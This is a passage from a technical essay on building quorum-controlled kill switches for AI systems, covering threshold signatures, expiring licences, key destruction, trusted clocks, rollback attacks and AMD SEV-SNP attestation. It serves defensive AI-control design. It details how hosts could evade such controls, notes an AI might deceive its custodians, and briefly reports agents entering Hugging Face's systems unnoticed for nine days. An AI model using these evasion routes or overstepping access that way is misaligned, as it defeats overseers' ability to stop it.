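No official standard for threshold signatures exists yet. RFC 9591 is an informational document, and NIST, the US standards institute, issued its call for threshold schemes only in January 2026. By October, NIST had listed 60 preliminary proposals, including FROST and several versions of threshold ECDSA, but had not confirmed deadlines for the full submissions.

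A large quantum computer could break FROST, as it could break ordinary Schnorr signatures. This risk matters most for locks built into chips, which may have to work for many years. NIST has already standardised signature methods meant to resist quantum computers, and a machine can count separate signatures of that kind today, but threshold versions are still proposals. For a small group of signers, counting separate signatures therefore seems the better default, unless the machine can only check a single signature or the membership will change often.

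### The same threshold in opposite directions

If n − m + 1 signers refuse, they block a decision, because only m − 1 are left to approve it. Shamir saw this as an advantage of threshold schemes, since a large enough majority can act and a large enough minority can stop it. For a kill switch, the effect of blocking a decision depends on what the signers are authorising.

You can learn very little about a kill switch from its signing threshold unless you know whether the signers must approve stopping the AI or letting it run. Under a 7-of-9 rule, three signers can keep the AI running by refusing to sign a stop order, or stop it by refusing to sign a permission to run.

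In an m-of-n scheme, m signers can authorise an action and n − m + 1 can block one by refusing to sign. These two numbers always add up to n + 1, so raising m by one means that forcing an action takes one more dishonest signer and blocking one takes one fewer. Only a larger group can make both harder. With nine signers, a 7-of-9 rule takes seven dishonest signers to force an action and three to block one, while a 5-of-9 rule takes five for either.

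A lost key, or a signer who is ill or offline, has the same effect as a refusal. If the nine signers sign permissions to run, they will notice a missing key at the next renewal. But if they only sign stop orders, three of them could lose their keys and nobody might find out until an emergency, when the remaining six are too few to authorise a stop. Signers of stop orders should practise regularly with harmless test messages.

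Brandão and Peralta ask designers to state separate thresholds for separate security properties, because a scheme may tolerate more dishonest participants when keeping its key secret than when producing signatures. They accept schemes in which an attacker can abort the signing if availability isn't critical. Availability is critical for stop orders, because an attacker can block one just by aborting the signature. For permissions to run, an aborted signature leads to a shutdown, which may be costly but is the default a cautious designer would want.

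The notation can also cause mistakes. *Threshold ECDSA with an Offline Recovery Party* (Battagliola, Longo and colleagues, 2020) uses t for the number of signers needed. *Fast Multiparty Threshold ECDSA with Fast Trustless Setup* (Gennaro and Goldfeder, 2018) uses t for the size of the largest group that cannot produce a signature, so t + 1 signers are needed. Someone who sets t = 3 for a group of five, intending to require three signers, may get a 4-of-5 rule instead, and two refusals would then be enough to block the action.

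### Independent thefts and shared flaws

The usual argument for a quorum is that stealing several keys is much harder than stealing one. Suppose that five signers operate a 3-of-5 rule and that each key has a 5% chance of being compromised in a given year. (The figure is only for illustration.) If the thefts are independent, the chance that an attacker gets at least three keys is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116,

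or about 0.12%. The factors 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three or four keys out of five. A single key would carry a risk of 5%, so the quorum has made a forged approval about 43 times less likely.

Now add a 1% chance of a flaw that exposes every key at once. All five signers might use the same model of key-storage device, for example, or the same faulty signing software. The total risk becomes

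0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00116 ≈ 0.0111,

or about 1.1%. That is almost ten times the earlier figure, and the shared flaw accounts for nearly all of it.

Adding signers hardly helps. Moving from 3-of-5 to 5-of-9 would cut the risk from independent thefts to about 0.003%, but the total would still be 1.0%. Ensuring that no single flaw can expose three keys would help much more. Suppose that two signers buy their devices from one maker, two from a second and one from a third, and that each maker's product independently has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw. There are now three possible flaws instead of one, but the total risk falls to about 0.44% because a thief who exploits one flaw still needs at least one more key.

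A flaw in this sense need not be technical. If one government can compel three of the five signers, or three of them rely on the same IT contractor, the effect on the quorum is the same. The arithmetic shows why the signers' independence matters more than their number.

The same calculation works for keys that fail to sign. If each of the nine keys carries a 5% risk, the chance of losing at least seven, enough to forge an approval, is about one in 39 million. The chance of losing at least three, enough to block one, is about 0.84%, or one in 120. A 7-of-9 rule is therefore much safer against forged approvals than against obstruction.

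### Refreshing shares and replacing signers

An attacker may steal one share this year and another next year. Shamir's remedy is to periodically give everyone new shares of the same secret. In the example, the signers could add 5x, which is zero at x = 0, to the original 7 + 3x to get 7 + 8x. The shares then change from 10, 13 and 16 to 15, 6 and 14. Signers 1 and 3 can still recover the secret, because 10 × 15 + 8 × 14 = 262, which reduces to 7. But an attacker who stole signer 1's old share and signer 3's new one would compute 10 × 10 + 8 × 14 = 212, which reduces to 8 instead of 7.

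This needs no dealer, because each signer can contribute a random line that is zero at x = 0, much as in distributed key generation. The public key stays the same, so the machines that check signatures need no update. An attacker must now collect m shares between one refresh and the next. Brandão and Peralta want designers to explain how their schemes could recover from this kind of gradual attack, but don't require a finished recovery procedure.

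Refreshing also lets the group replace a signer. The remaining members create new shares for themselves and the newcomer but not for the departing signer, whose old share doesn't work with the new ones. Battagliola and colleagues designed a threshold ECDSA protocol for a related case, in which a reserve signer is offline when the others create the key. The protocol would suit a backup that normally stays in a vault.

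However, refreshing the shares doesn't change the key itself. Under a 2-of-3 rule, two former signers who kept their old shares from the same period can still produce valid signatures, however many refreshes have happened since, and nobody can prove that they have deleted a share. If enough old shares to sign may have survived, the only safe course is to create a new key and replace the public key on every machine. This may be impossible if the manufacturer fixed the public key in the chip.

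Removing a signer is simpler with separate signatures. The machine deletes the person's public key from its list, which makes any private key they kept useless. Delivering the new list is harder, because the host controls the machine's network and disks and could hold back the update or restore an older list that still includes a dismissed signer. The machine therefore needs a version number that the host can't roll back.

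### Protecting the rule itself

Whoever can change the list of signers or the threshold can bypass the quorum. If seven of nine signers must approve a licence but five can change the threshold, those five can lower it to five and then issue the licence themselves. The real threshold is the smallest number of people who can cause the action by any means, including replacing the program that counts the signatures.

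Tolkachev's bootloader shows how easily this can happen. Two maintainers with the power to approve firmware could release a version that overwrites the bootloader and its stored keys. When asked, Tolkachev agreed that nothing in the STM32F4's hardware would prevent this, because firmware with enough privileges can switch off the memory's write protection. His project could accept this risk because its maintainers were colleagues who wanted the device to stay secure. Designers of a kill switch can't assume that of its signers. They also have to consider the chip vendor, which could replace a 7-of-9 rule with a 1-of-1 rule if it can install new firmware on its own authority.

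Using the same threshold for both decisions isn't enough either. Seven of nine signers coerced for a single day could expel the other two and lower the threshold to one, making a temporary loss of control permanent. Adding members can also remove a minority's veto. If a 7-of-9 group admits two more people and keeps m at seven, blocking a decision takes five refusals instead of three, so three signers who had been refusing to license a dangerous system could no longer block it.

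A sensible design would therefore require more signatures to change the rules than to issue an ordinary order, and would announce each change some days before it takes effect so that the other signers have time to object or raise the alarm. But a higher threshold also leaves less room for lost keys, because losing n − m + 1 of the n keys blocks any action that needs m signatures. If all nine signers must approve every change, one lost key makes it impossible to replace anyone, including the person who lost it. Requiring eight would allow for one lost key, but losing a second would permanently prevent changes to the membership.

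## Turning a refusal into a shutdown: stop orders, expiring licences and destroyed keys

Once the signers have decided to stop an AI, they can send a signed stop order to the machines that run it, refuse to renew a licence, or destroy enough shares of a decryption key that nobody can ever unlock the model's weights again. A hostile host can block messages, and these methods behave very differently when messages don't get through.

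A stop order is the fastest of the three methods. The machine checks the signatures and halts within seconds, and the signers only have to act when they want a shutdown. But if the order never arrives, the AI keeps running. Each order should also name the particular run it ends, because otherwise an outsider who recorded an earlier order could replay it to shut down a lawful service.

With a licence, silence stops the AI, although only after a delay. A host that blocks the signers' messages merely loses its next renewal.

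Signers can destroy their key shares without sending the host a message, since each signer erases a share on their own premises. However, this has no effect on a machine that has already received the key.

| Method | Network cut | Signers unreachable | Host blocks messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed stop order | AI keeps running | Nobody can issue the order, so the AI keeps running | AI keeps running |
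| Expiring licence | AI stops when the licence runs out | AI stops when the licence runs out | AI stops when the licence runs out |
| Destroyed key shares | Signers can still destroy their shares; machines that hold the key keep running | Nobody can confirm the destruction, but nobody can collect shares to start a new machine either | Host can't prevent the destruction; machines that hold the key keep running |

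A design can combine all three, keeping key destruction for a model that should never run again.

### The licence cycle

In Petrie's off-switch design, each of the many locks on a chip goes through the same cycle:

1. The lock starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on, so the chip can't do useful work yet.
2. The lock generates a nonce, and the chip's owner passes it to the signers.
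3. If the signers approve, they sign a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The owner returns the licence. The lock checks the signature and the nonce, then adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Every operation reduces the allowance by one.
6. At zero, the lock halts the part of the chip that it controls.

This nonce is not secret, unlike the nonces in FROST. It makes every request different, so an old licence never fits a new request, and the signers don't have to trust the owner who carries the messages. Petrie uses random 128-bit numbers. In his example, a million chips with a thousand locks each renew twice a day for five years, which takes about 3.7 trillion licences. The chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is then about 1 in 10²⁶.

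But a nonce doesn't stop a host from hoarding licences. If each licence adds to the machine's allowance of running time, a host that obtains ten one-day licences in a morning can keep running for up to ten days after the signers decide to stop it. The signers must keep track of the licences they have issued to each machine, or the machine must cap its allowance.

The host could also hold back a signed licence and deliver it weeks later. A machine can guard against this by measuring the licence's life from when the machine created the nonce, so a licence delivered late has already partly or wholly expired.

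### How long a licence should last

Whether the signers refuse or the connection fails, the machine receives no new licence. The length of the licence therefore determines both how long a dangerous system can run after a refusal and how long a lawful one can run during an outage. The figures below assume that the refusal or outage begins just after a renewal.

| Licence length | Longest run after a refusal | Longest outage a lawful user survives | Minimum renewals per year |
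|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 52,560 |
| One day | One day | One day | 365 |
| One month | One month | One month | 12 |

Lawful users can't count on having a licence's full period to get through an outage, because the outage may begin just before a renewal. If a machine renews its one-day licence early, every six hours, it has at least 18 hours left when an outage begins. It can still run for at most 24 hours after a refusal, but this schedule requires four times as many signatures as daily renewal.

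In Petrie's design, the allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a brief power cut during a network outage stops a lawful user immediately, however long the licence was.

Ten-minute licences would need automated signing, because no group of people can consider a request every ten minutes, day and night. An outsider could also shut down a lawful service just by blocking its connection for ten minutes. The days-long licences that Petrie prefers leave time to find another route for the messages, such as a satellite link or storage devices carried by hand.

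A month-long licence is convenient for users but very slow to expire in an emergency. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI discovered the connection nine days after the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. If outside signers had learned of it the same day and refused to renew, the agents could have run for about 39 days in total with 30-day licences, ten days with one-day licences and nine days with ten-minute licences. Shortening the licence from 30 days to one would have cut that time by about 29 days, but shortening it to ten minutes would have cut only one more. Ten-minute licences are worthwhile only if the signers can detect trouble within hours.

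The signers could normally issue day-long licences and switch to ten-minute ones when they are suspicious but undecided. Switching doesn't shorten licences already issued, so it helps only if they become suspicious before they are sure. For most purposes, a licence of about a day, combined with a stop order for cooperative hosts, seems a reasonable compromise.

### Work counters and clocks

An expiring licence needs a reliable way to measure its use. Petrie's locks count operations. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists other quantities a chip could meter, such as the energy it consumes or the data it moves to memory, and suggests tracking several at once to make tampering harder.

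Counting work needs no clock, but it limits how much the AI computes rather than when. An allowance for one day of continuous work would last 24 days at an hour a day. A host could also leave the chip powered but idle after a refusal and use the remaining allowance months later. For an emergency shutdown, a licence should therefore also have a time limit.

A time limit also suits a protected program on an AMD processor, because the program can't easily count the work of separate AI chips. But the host normally controls the time that a virtual machine reads. These processors have a time stamp counter (TSC), a register that counts up at a steady rate. The hypervisor can scale this count and add an offset before a virtual machine reads it. Dadhania (2023), in *Secure TSC for AMD SEV-SNP guests*, warns that a malicious hypervisor can prevent the virtual machine's counter from moving forward.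 A licence that relies on that counter would then never expire.

AMD's remedy is Secure TSC, an optional feature of SEV-SNP. It stores the scale and the offset in the virtual machine's encrypted memory, where the hypervisor can't change them. The AMD Secure Processor sets both values for the machine's first virtual processor, and the machine requests them for the others over an encrypted channel. The underlying count continues while the machine is paused, so the hypervisor shouldn't be able to extend a licence by pausing it. The hypervisor could still try to intercept the machine's reads of the counter. A Linux change by Dadhania (2025), in *x86/sev*, makes the virtual machine shut down if that happens.

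The host still chooses the counter's frequency when it launches the machine. The program inside can read the frequency from a read-only register, and should use that figure rather than assume one. Dadhania notes in another *x86/sev* patch that the reported frequency is typically about 0.2% off, an error of about three minutes in a day or 86 minutes in 30 days. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-38508* lists this as a security flaw because it can disrupt time-sensitive software, but it would hardly matter for a licence.

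A bigger concern is that the signers may not know whether Secure TSC is on. Asad and colleagues say that attestation doesn't directly cover it. The protected program should therefore check for Secure TSC when it starts and exit if it is off. The signers can then use the attestation report to confirm that they are dealing with a program that makes this check.

Secure TSC measures elapsed time but doesn't provide the date. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of digital clocks, existing services for trusted time inside TEEs don't synchronise securely with the outside world. A licence would need that synchronisation to expire at noon on Friday, but not to expire 24 hours after the creation of a nonce.

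TEEs without a protected clock need another source of time. The main example is Intel's SGX, which protects a single program rather than a whole virtual machine. Some researchers have used the clock in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip. But *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker can misconfigure a TPM so that its clock drifts by up to 32.5%, which could stretch a one-day licence to almost 36 hours.

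TriHaRd makes a group of machines compare clocks with each other and with a remote time server. An earlier system, Triad, let machines adopt the fastest clock in the group, so one dishonest host could push all the others into the future. In a kill switch, this would make licences expire early and shut down lawful users. TriHaRd uses the other machines' clocks only as a check. It tolerates dishonest hosts as long as they control fewer than half of the machines, which the signers can't assume if one host owns the whole cluster. Secure TSC fits the problem better because it doesn't depend on other machines being honest, although the signers must then also trust the whole operating system inside the virtual machine.

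### Restored snapshots and cloned machines

A reliable clock or counter may not be enough if the host can return the machine to an earlier state. Suppose the host saves a complete copy, called a snapshot, of a machine with 24 hours left on its licence. The host can let the machine use up those hours, then restore the snapshot and get another 24. It can also start ten copies at once and get 240 machine-hours from the same licence. Researchers call the first a rollback attack and the second a forking attack. The defence against both is state continuity, which *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) defines as a guarantee that a program's state evolves continuously and never rolls back.

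SEV-SNP provides part of this guarantee, since it detects when a hypervisor puts old contents back into a running machine's memory. But it also has legitimate functions for saving and moving machines. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface* (2024) describes one that saves a virtual machine to disk and resumes it later, and a component called a Migration Agent that helps move a running machine to another server. If a kill switch allows either, its designer must make sure that a saved copy can resume only once, so it would be simpler to allow neither.

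If the program stores its allowance as "24 hours left", a copy restored from that snapshot has 24 hours left again. Storing a deadline instead, such as a particular value of a protected clock, prevents this on the same running server. Clones could still run side by side until the deadline, but not beyond it. A work counter has no equivalent protection, because the restored copy has no record of the operations performed since the snapshot.

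#### Old data on the disk

SEV-SNP protects memory but not the disk. *Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that blocks an account after ten wrong passwords and keeps the count in a file. Encryption prevents the host from reading or forging the file, but not from replacing it with an older version. While the program is running, it can detect the replacement by checking the file against information in its memory. So the attacker first crashes the machine, which clears the memory, and then restores the old disk. The restarted program cannot distinguish this from an ordinary crash, and the attacker gets another ten guesses. An allowance stored on disk would be open to the same attack.

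The easiest solution is to keep the allowance only in memory and start from zero at every restart, as Petrie's design does, so that an old disk contains no allowance to restore. But some information has to survive a restart, including the current list of signers, which the host must not be able to roll back.

#### Monotonic counters

A monotonic counter is a number in protected hardware that can only increase. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) describes a system, PALÆMON, that uses one. When PALÆMON starts, it compares the counter with a version number in its database and exits if they differ. If they match, it raises the counter by one before accepting any requests. The database on disk is then out of date, so a second copy started from it would exit. Only an orderly shutdown makes the two numbers match again. PALÆMON therefore treats a crash as an attack. This is safe, but a power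 cut can put a lawful system out of service until someone intervenes.

Hardware counters are slow and wear out. Those in Intel's SGX allow at most 20 increments a second, and *CRISP* (2024) reports similar problems with the counters in TPMs. It recommends a type of protected flash memory that lasts much longer. These limits are serious for a busy database but matter less for a list of signers, which may change only a few times a year.

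The counter's location is more of a problem for a kill switch. The counter must be inside the TEE, or at least have a protected connection to it. Otherwise, the host could tamper with the values it returns. The counter also normally belongs to one server, so a program can't stop there and continue elsewhere with the same counter. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) proposes to move the counter's value along with the program and to end the program if the new server doesn't load it correctly.

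#### Keeping copies on other machines

Several machines can also store the latest state for each other. Chu and colleagues' Rollbaccine sends copies of disk writes to other machines and uses them to repair the disk after a rollback. It requires no changes to applications and slowed them by no more than 19% in most tests.

Chu and colleagues distinguish between detecting a rollback and resisting it. A system that only detects the attack refuses to continue, which turns the rollback into a denial of service, while one that resists it recovers the missing data and keeps running. For stopping an AI, detection is enough. Resistance mainly helps lawful users, who would otherwise lose service whenever an attacker or a fault damaged their disk.

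Copies are useful only if the host can't roll all of them back. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) presents a recovery method that needs neither monotonic counters nor persistent storage. It works even if every copy is rolled back at some point, provided this doesn't happen too often. A host that owns all the machines can roll them back as often as it likes, so some copies would have to be on machines owned by the signers or by someone else the host doesn't control.

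### Destroying the key

The developer encrypts the weights and divides the decryption key among the signers so that they can destroy it. Under a 7-of-9 rule, nobody can rebuild the key once three signers have destroyed their shares. Machines that already hold the key can keep running until their licences expire and they erase it, after which nobody can decrypt the weights.

In the short term, destroying a key share achieves no more than refusing to use it. But signers who refuse can change their minds later, or a government or a thief can pressure them. Once a share is destroyed, its signer can no longer use it. Destruction is therefore suitable when the signers never want anyone to run the model again, but not when they are responding to an alarm that may turn out to be false.

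Allowing signers to destroy their key shares also means that three dishonest signers could permanently destroy a model that cost a fortune to train. The developer could guard against this by keeping a spare copy of the key or the unencrypted weights, but then the destruction wouldn't be final. The signers also can't verify that the others have destroyed their shares. If one of the three secretly kept a share, seven would remain, which is enough to recover the key. It is safer for all nine signers to destroy their shares, because the key could then be recovered only if at least seven of them cheated.

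#### Running the whole model under encryption

The main weakness of this method is that the key has to be in the machine's memory while the model runs. A proposal on an online forum would avoid this with fully homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. The developer would train and run the AI entirely in encrypted form. Custodians whose identities were secret would hold shares of the key, and nobody could give the AI readable input or receive readable output without a quorum of them. The quorum would combine their shares inside a program protected by indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of hiding how a program works even from whoever runs it, so that the complete key would never be visible. If the AI behaved badly, the custodians would destroy enough shares to prevent a quorum.

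In theory, this has an advantage over a TEE. A host that opened the server and copied its memory would find only encrypted weights, so the model's secrecy would depend on mathematics rather than on AMD's hardware. The proposer argues that this makes a stolen model useless, which an ordinary power switch can't do.

One critic replied that giving several people keys to a shutdown switch for the server room would work nearly as well, which underrates the scheme's protection against theft. But the critic was right that the switch was never the weak part. The custodians have to read the AI's output to judge whether it is dangerous, so the AI can still deceive or persuade them. Another critic made this point and added that the same applies to any outside system the AI needs to use. The proposer agreed that people remain the weakest part and called the scheme a marginal improvement over a physical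 switch.

The proposer also conceded that the scheme would take a great deal of computation and that sending all input and output through a quorum would create a bottleneck. The bottleneck might be tolerable for a model that answers a few important questions a day, but if an agent took thousands of actions an hour, the custodians would have to decrypt every one. They would need to automate this, and the AI could then do a great deal of harm before anyone read its output.

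## How AMD SEV-SNP isolates a machine and proves what it runs

Before the signers release a model's key to a program on the host's machine, they need SEV-SNP to isolate that program from the host's software and prove that it is the one they approved. Without the isolation, the proof would mean little, because the hypervisor could change the program just after it started.

AMD's earlier technologies, SEV and SEV-ES, encrypted a virtual machine's memory and registers. SEV-SNP added protection against tampering and arrived with the third generation of AMD's EPYC server processors in 2021, according to Singh's *SEV-SNP Overview*. The fullest accounts of how it works come from AMD's own specifications and from Asad and colleagues, who work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company. Both explain the intended design well, but neither is a neutral judge of how well it works in practice.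 In its 2020 white paper, AMD tells readers to treat each description as a goal, not a guarantee.

### A separate key for each machine

When a virtual machine starts, the AMD Secure Processor, a small ARM processor on the same chip as the main cores, generates a random encryption key for it. The Secure Processor starts before the main cores and runs its own firmware, and software on the main cores can't read its internal state. The Secure Processor passes the key directly to the memory controller, the circuit that moves data between the processor and the memory chips.

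From then on, the controller encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to its private memory and decrypts it when the machine reads it back. The hardware labels each memory access with a number that identifies the virtual machine, and this number selects the key. A hypervisor that reads the same memory gets only ciphertext. Data inside the processor stays unencrypted for speed.

The encryption also depends on the physical address, so the hypervisor can't copy ciphertext to another address and have it decrypt to the same data. However, writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The hypervisor can therefore see when a value changes and when it returns to an earlier one, and researchers have inferred secrets from such patterns. Newer EPYC processors can hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor, and the virtual machine's owner can require this.

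Some data has to leave the protected memory, for example to reach a disk or a network. The virtual machine marks certain pages as shared, and the hypervisor can read them, so the program must encrypt any secrets before putting them there. For its EPYC 9005 processors, AMD lists a feature called Trusted I/O that avoids this step for devices that support it. The virtual machine checks the device's identity and firmware, then gives it direct access to private memory.

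### The Reverse Map Table

Encryption doesn't stop the hypervisor from rearranging memory. A virtual machine uses its own set of addresses, and the hypervisor decides which physical page of memory each one maps to. Without further protection, the hypervisor could redirect an address to a different page, or save a page's ciphertext and put it back later.

SEV-SNP prevents this with the Reverse Map Table, which has a 16-byte entry for every 4-kilobyte page of the server's memory, so a server with a terabyte of memory needs a table of about four gigabytes. Each entry records which virtual machine owns the page, the page's address within that machine, and whether the machine has accepted it. The processor checks the table whenever a virtual machine uses its private memory and whenever the hypervisor tries to write to a page.

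Only the virtual machine can accept a page. Suppose it has accepted physical page X at its address A, and the hypervisor wants it to read page Y instead:

1. The hypervisor assigns Y to the virtual machine at address A. The processor automatically marks Y as not yet accepted.
2. The hypervisor redirects address A from X to Y.
3. The virtual machine reads address A. The processor sees that the machine hasn't accepted Y and raises an exception instead of returning data.
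4. The virtual machine has already accepted a page at A, so the exception shows that the hypervisor has switched pages. The machine should shut down.

The fourth step depends on the virtual machine's software. If its operating system accepted address A a second time, the hypervisor could switch between X and Y at any time. The signers therefore need to review both the program that checks their signatures and how the operating system handles this exception.

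Restoring old ciphertext to a private page also fails. The processor blocks the hypervisor from writing to the page while the virtual machine owns it, and if the hypervisor takes the page back to write to it, the page loses its accepted status. The Reverse Map Table also keeps network cards and other devices out of private pages, unless the virtual machine has admitted them through Trusted I/O.

### Registers and requests for help

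A hypervisor regularly pauses a virtual machine to run something else, and at that moment the processor's registers may contain part of a key. The processor saves the registers in an encrypted page that the hypervisor can't change, then restores them when the machine resumes. The hypervisor can still detect when the machine paused and why.

The virtual machine also needs the hypervisor's help to use disks and networks and to get information about the hardware. An ordinary hypervisor reads the details of a request from the virtual machine's registers. Under SEV-SNP, the virtual machine's own software copies only the necessary values into a shared page and calls the hypervisor to act on them.

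The software must then check the reply, because the hypervisor may give a false one. The software can check claims about the processor's features against a table that the Secure Processor validated at launch, according to Linux kernel documentation. It has no similar way to check whether a disk has returned the latest version of a file, so the hypervisor can still roll back a disk.

### Privilege levels inside the machine

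SEV-SNP can also protect programs in the same virtual machine from each other. It has four privilege levels, numbered 0 to 3, with level 0 the most powerful. The Reverse Map Table records which levels may read, write or execute each page. Software at level 0 starts with full access and sets how much the other levels get.

A kill switch could run its signature-checking program at level 0 and the AI's software at level 2. An AI that took over its own operating system could then read its own weights, but it couldn't read the decryption key or alter the licence check.

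But the hypervisor decides when each level runs. A hostile host could keep running level 2 and never let level 0 check whether the licence has expired. To prevent this, the AI's software would have to depend on level 0 for something it needs every few seconds or minutes.

### The launch measurement

The hypervisor builds a virtual machine by giving the Secure Processor its initial contents one page at a time. For each page, the Secure Processor updates a running hash, using the SHA-384 hash function:

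Dₙ = SHA-384(Dₙ₋₁, SHA-384(pageₙ), addressₙ, typeₙ, permissionsₙ)

Dₙ₋₁ is the hash after the previous page, and the permissions are those of the four privilege levels. The 48-byte hash after the last page is the launch measurement. Suppose a program fills three pages and the host alters one byte of the second. D₂ changes, and so does D₃, because the Secure Processor computes D₃ from D₂. To hide the change, the host would have to find a third page that produces the expected D₃, which SHA-384 makes infeasible.

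The measurement covers each page's address and access permissions as well as its contents. If it covered only the contents, the host could load genuine pages at the wrong addresses, so that the program jumped to the wrong instructions, or let level 2 write to a page that belongs to level 0, without changing the measurement.

In a typical launch, the measurement covers the virtual machine's start-up firmware, the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), the kernel's command line, a small initial file system, and the processor's starting state. Signers should confirm this for their own setup, because AMD's attestation guide for EPYC 9004 processors called for particular versions of the firmware and of QEMU (the host program that creates the virtual machine) to check the kernel and its command line.

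The Secure Processor leaves the contents of a few initial pages out of the measurement. One contains the random keys that the virtual machine uses to communicate with the Secure Processor. If the measurement included them, it would change at every launch and nobody could predict it. Asad and colleagues describe the contents of the table of processor features as part of the measurement in one place and as excluded in another. A cautious signer would assume that the measurement excludes them and rely on the Secure Processor's separate check.

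Most importantly, the measurement omits everything the machine loads after it boots, including programs on its disk, downloaded code and the model's weights. Two virtual machines with the same measurement could run different models, so the measured software must check whatever it loads. For example, the kernel's command line can contain a hash that covers the whole disk, and the kernel can reject any block that doesn't match. The measurement covers the command line, so it indirectly covers the disk.

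#### The identity block

An attestation report normally reveals a wrong program only after the program has started. The owner of a virtual machine can prevent it from starting with an identity block, a signed statement of the expected measurement and policy. The hypervisor gives the block to the Secure Processor, which compares it with what the hypervisor loaded and does not start the machine if they differ.

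The block is optional, and a hostile host can leave it out or supply one it has signed itself. The signers can detect either change if they check the hash of the block's signing key, which each attestation report contains.

With identity blocks, the signers could also accept any program signed with an approved key instead of updating their list of measurements for every new software version. But whoever holds that key could approve a program that ignores the quorum, so the key needs at least as much protection as the signers' own keys. Ideally, a quorum would produce the signature jointly with a threshold scheme.

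### What the report contains

Software in a running virtual machine can request an attestation report from the Secure Processor at any time. The request is encrypted when it passes through the hypervisor, so the hypervisor can block it but can't read or alter it. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) defines the report's format. The table lists the fields that matter most to a kill switch, including the mitigation vectors, which Asad and colleagues say were added in version 5 of the report.

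| Field | Contents | What the signers should require |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The 48-byte launch measurement | The value for the program they approved |
| Policy | Rules fixed at launch | Debugging and migration switched off |
| Report data | 64 bytes chosen by the virtual machine's software | Their own nonce and the program's public key |
| Privilege level | The level attached to the request | The level at which the approved program runs |
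| TCB versions | Versions of the firmware and microcode | No component older than their minimum |
| Chip identity | A number unique to the processor | A chip on their list, if they keep one |
| Platform flags | Settings such as ciphertext hiding, and whether a start-up memory check finished | The settings on which their design relies |
| Mitigation vectors | Security fixes active at launch and now | The necessary fixes in both |

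The signers need to check the policy as well as the measurement. If the policy allows debugging, the hypervisor can have the Secure Processor decrypt the virtual machine's memory. The host could then read the model's key as soon as it arrived, even though the approved program had started with the right measurement. The policy can't change after launch, so the signers only need to check it once for each machine.

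The report data connects the report to a particular exchange with a signer. The signer sends a 32-byte nonce, and the program creates a fresh pair of keys. The program requests a report whose 64 bytes of report data contain the nonce and a 32-byte hash of the new public key. The nonce shows that the report is recent. The hash shows which public key belongs to the attested program, so the signer can encrypt a secret that only this program can read.

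AMD's firmware lets the host request a report about a virtual machine. This report has a genuine signature and the correct measurement, but its report data is all zeros and its privilege-level field contains a special value. A signer who checked only the measurement, and not these two fields, could accept the report and send a secret straight to the host.

The report also contains an identifier that stays the same for as long as the virtual machine exists. Signers could use it to tell a machine renewing its licence from a new one making its first request.

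#### Four sets of version numbers

The TCB version is a set of numbers for the firmware and microcode that SEV-SNP relies on. Each report includes four of these sets, because the host can update the Secure Processor's firmware while virtual machines are running:

- **Current:** the versions running now.
- **Launch:** the versions running when the virtual machine started.
- **Committed:** the oldest versions to which the host can still return.
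- **Reported:** the versions from which the chip derived the key that signed the report.

AMD gives the example of a server that moves from firmware 1.51.1 to 1.51.21. The host can try the new version and go back if something goes wrong. Once the host commits to 1.51.21, the firmware rejects older versions. Until then, the reported version can't be newer than the committed one. So if a signer requires a minimum reported version, a host that meets it can't later return to anything older than that minimum.

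The launch version matters too, because a host could start a virtual machine on firmware with a known flaw, exploit the flaw, and then install the fixed version without restarting the machine. The reported version would look fine, but the launch version would show that the machine started on the flawed firmware.

Signers should compare each component of the TCB version separately. On AMD's third- and fourth-generation EPYC processors, the TCB version is a single 64-bit number with the microcode version in its highest bits, so new microcode can make the whole number larger even if the SEV-SNP firmware is out of date. The EPYC 9005 processors arrange the components differently and add another, so the software that checks reports must take the processor family into account.

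### From AMD's root key to the chip

The signers can rely on a report's signature only if they can trace it to AMD. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes a chain of three keys. AMD's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, which signs a certificate for the chip's VCEK, which signs the report. Each processor family has its own root key. The root and intermediate certificates are valid for 25 years, and the VCEK certificate is valid for seven.

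The chip derives its VCEK from the TCB version and a secret that AMD fused into the chip during manufacture, so the key changes when the firmware does. This is meant to prevent old firmware from producing the signing key of newer firmware, so that AMD can recover from a firmware flaw without replacing the processor.

Repeated hashing achieves this. The example below is a simplified illustration with only four firmware versions and one version number. H is a hash function, and the seed is the fused secret:

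- Version 4 receives s₄ = H(seed)
- Version 3 receives s₃ = H(s₄)
- Version 2 receives s₂ = H(s₃)
- Version 1 receives s₁ = H(s₂)

When the chip starts, its built-in boot code hashes the seed a number of times that depends on the firmware version and gives the firmware only the result. The firmware turns that result into a signing key. Version 3 can hash its secret, s₃, to get the secrets of versions 2 and 1, which it may need to read data that the older firmware protected. It can't compute version 4's secret, s₄, because that would mean reversing the hash.

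Suppose an attacker exploits a flaw in version 2 and copies s₂. The attacker can forge that chip's reports for versions 1 and 2, but not for versions 3 and 4. Once AMD releases version 3 with a fix, the signers can raise their minimum to 3 and so reject any report forged with s₂. If they keep accepting version 2, the chain of hashes doesn't protect them from these forgeries.

All of this depends on keeping the seed secret, because anyone who reads it can compute the key for every version. Researchers have read the seed on first-generation SEV-SNP processors, so raising the minimum version does not protect them.

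#### A key for a whole cloud provider

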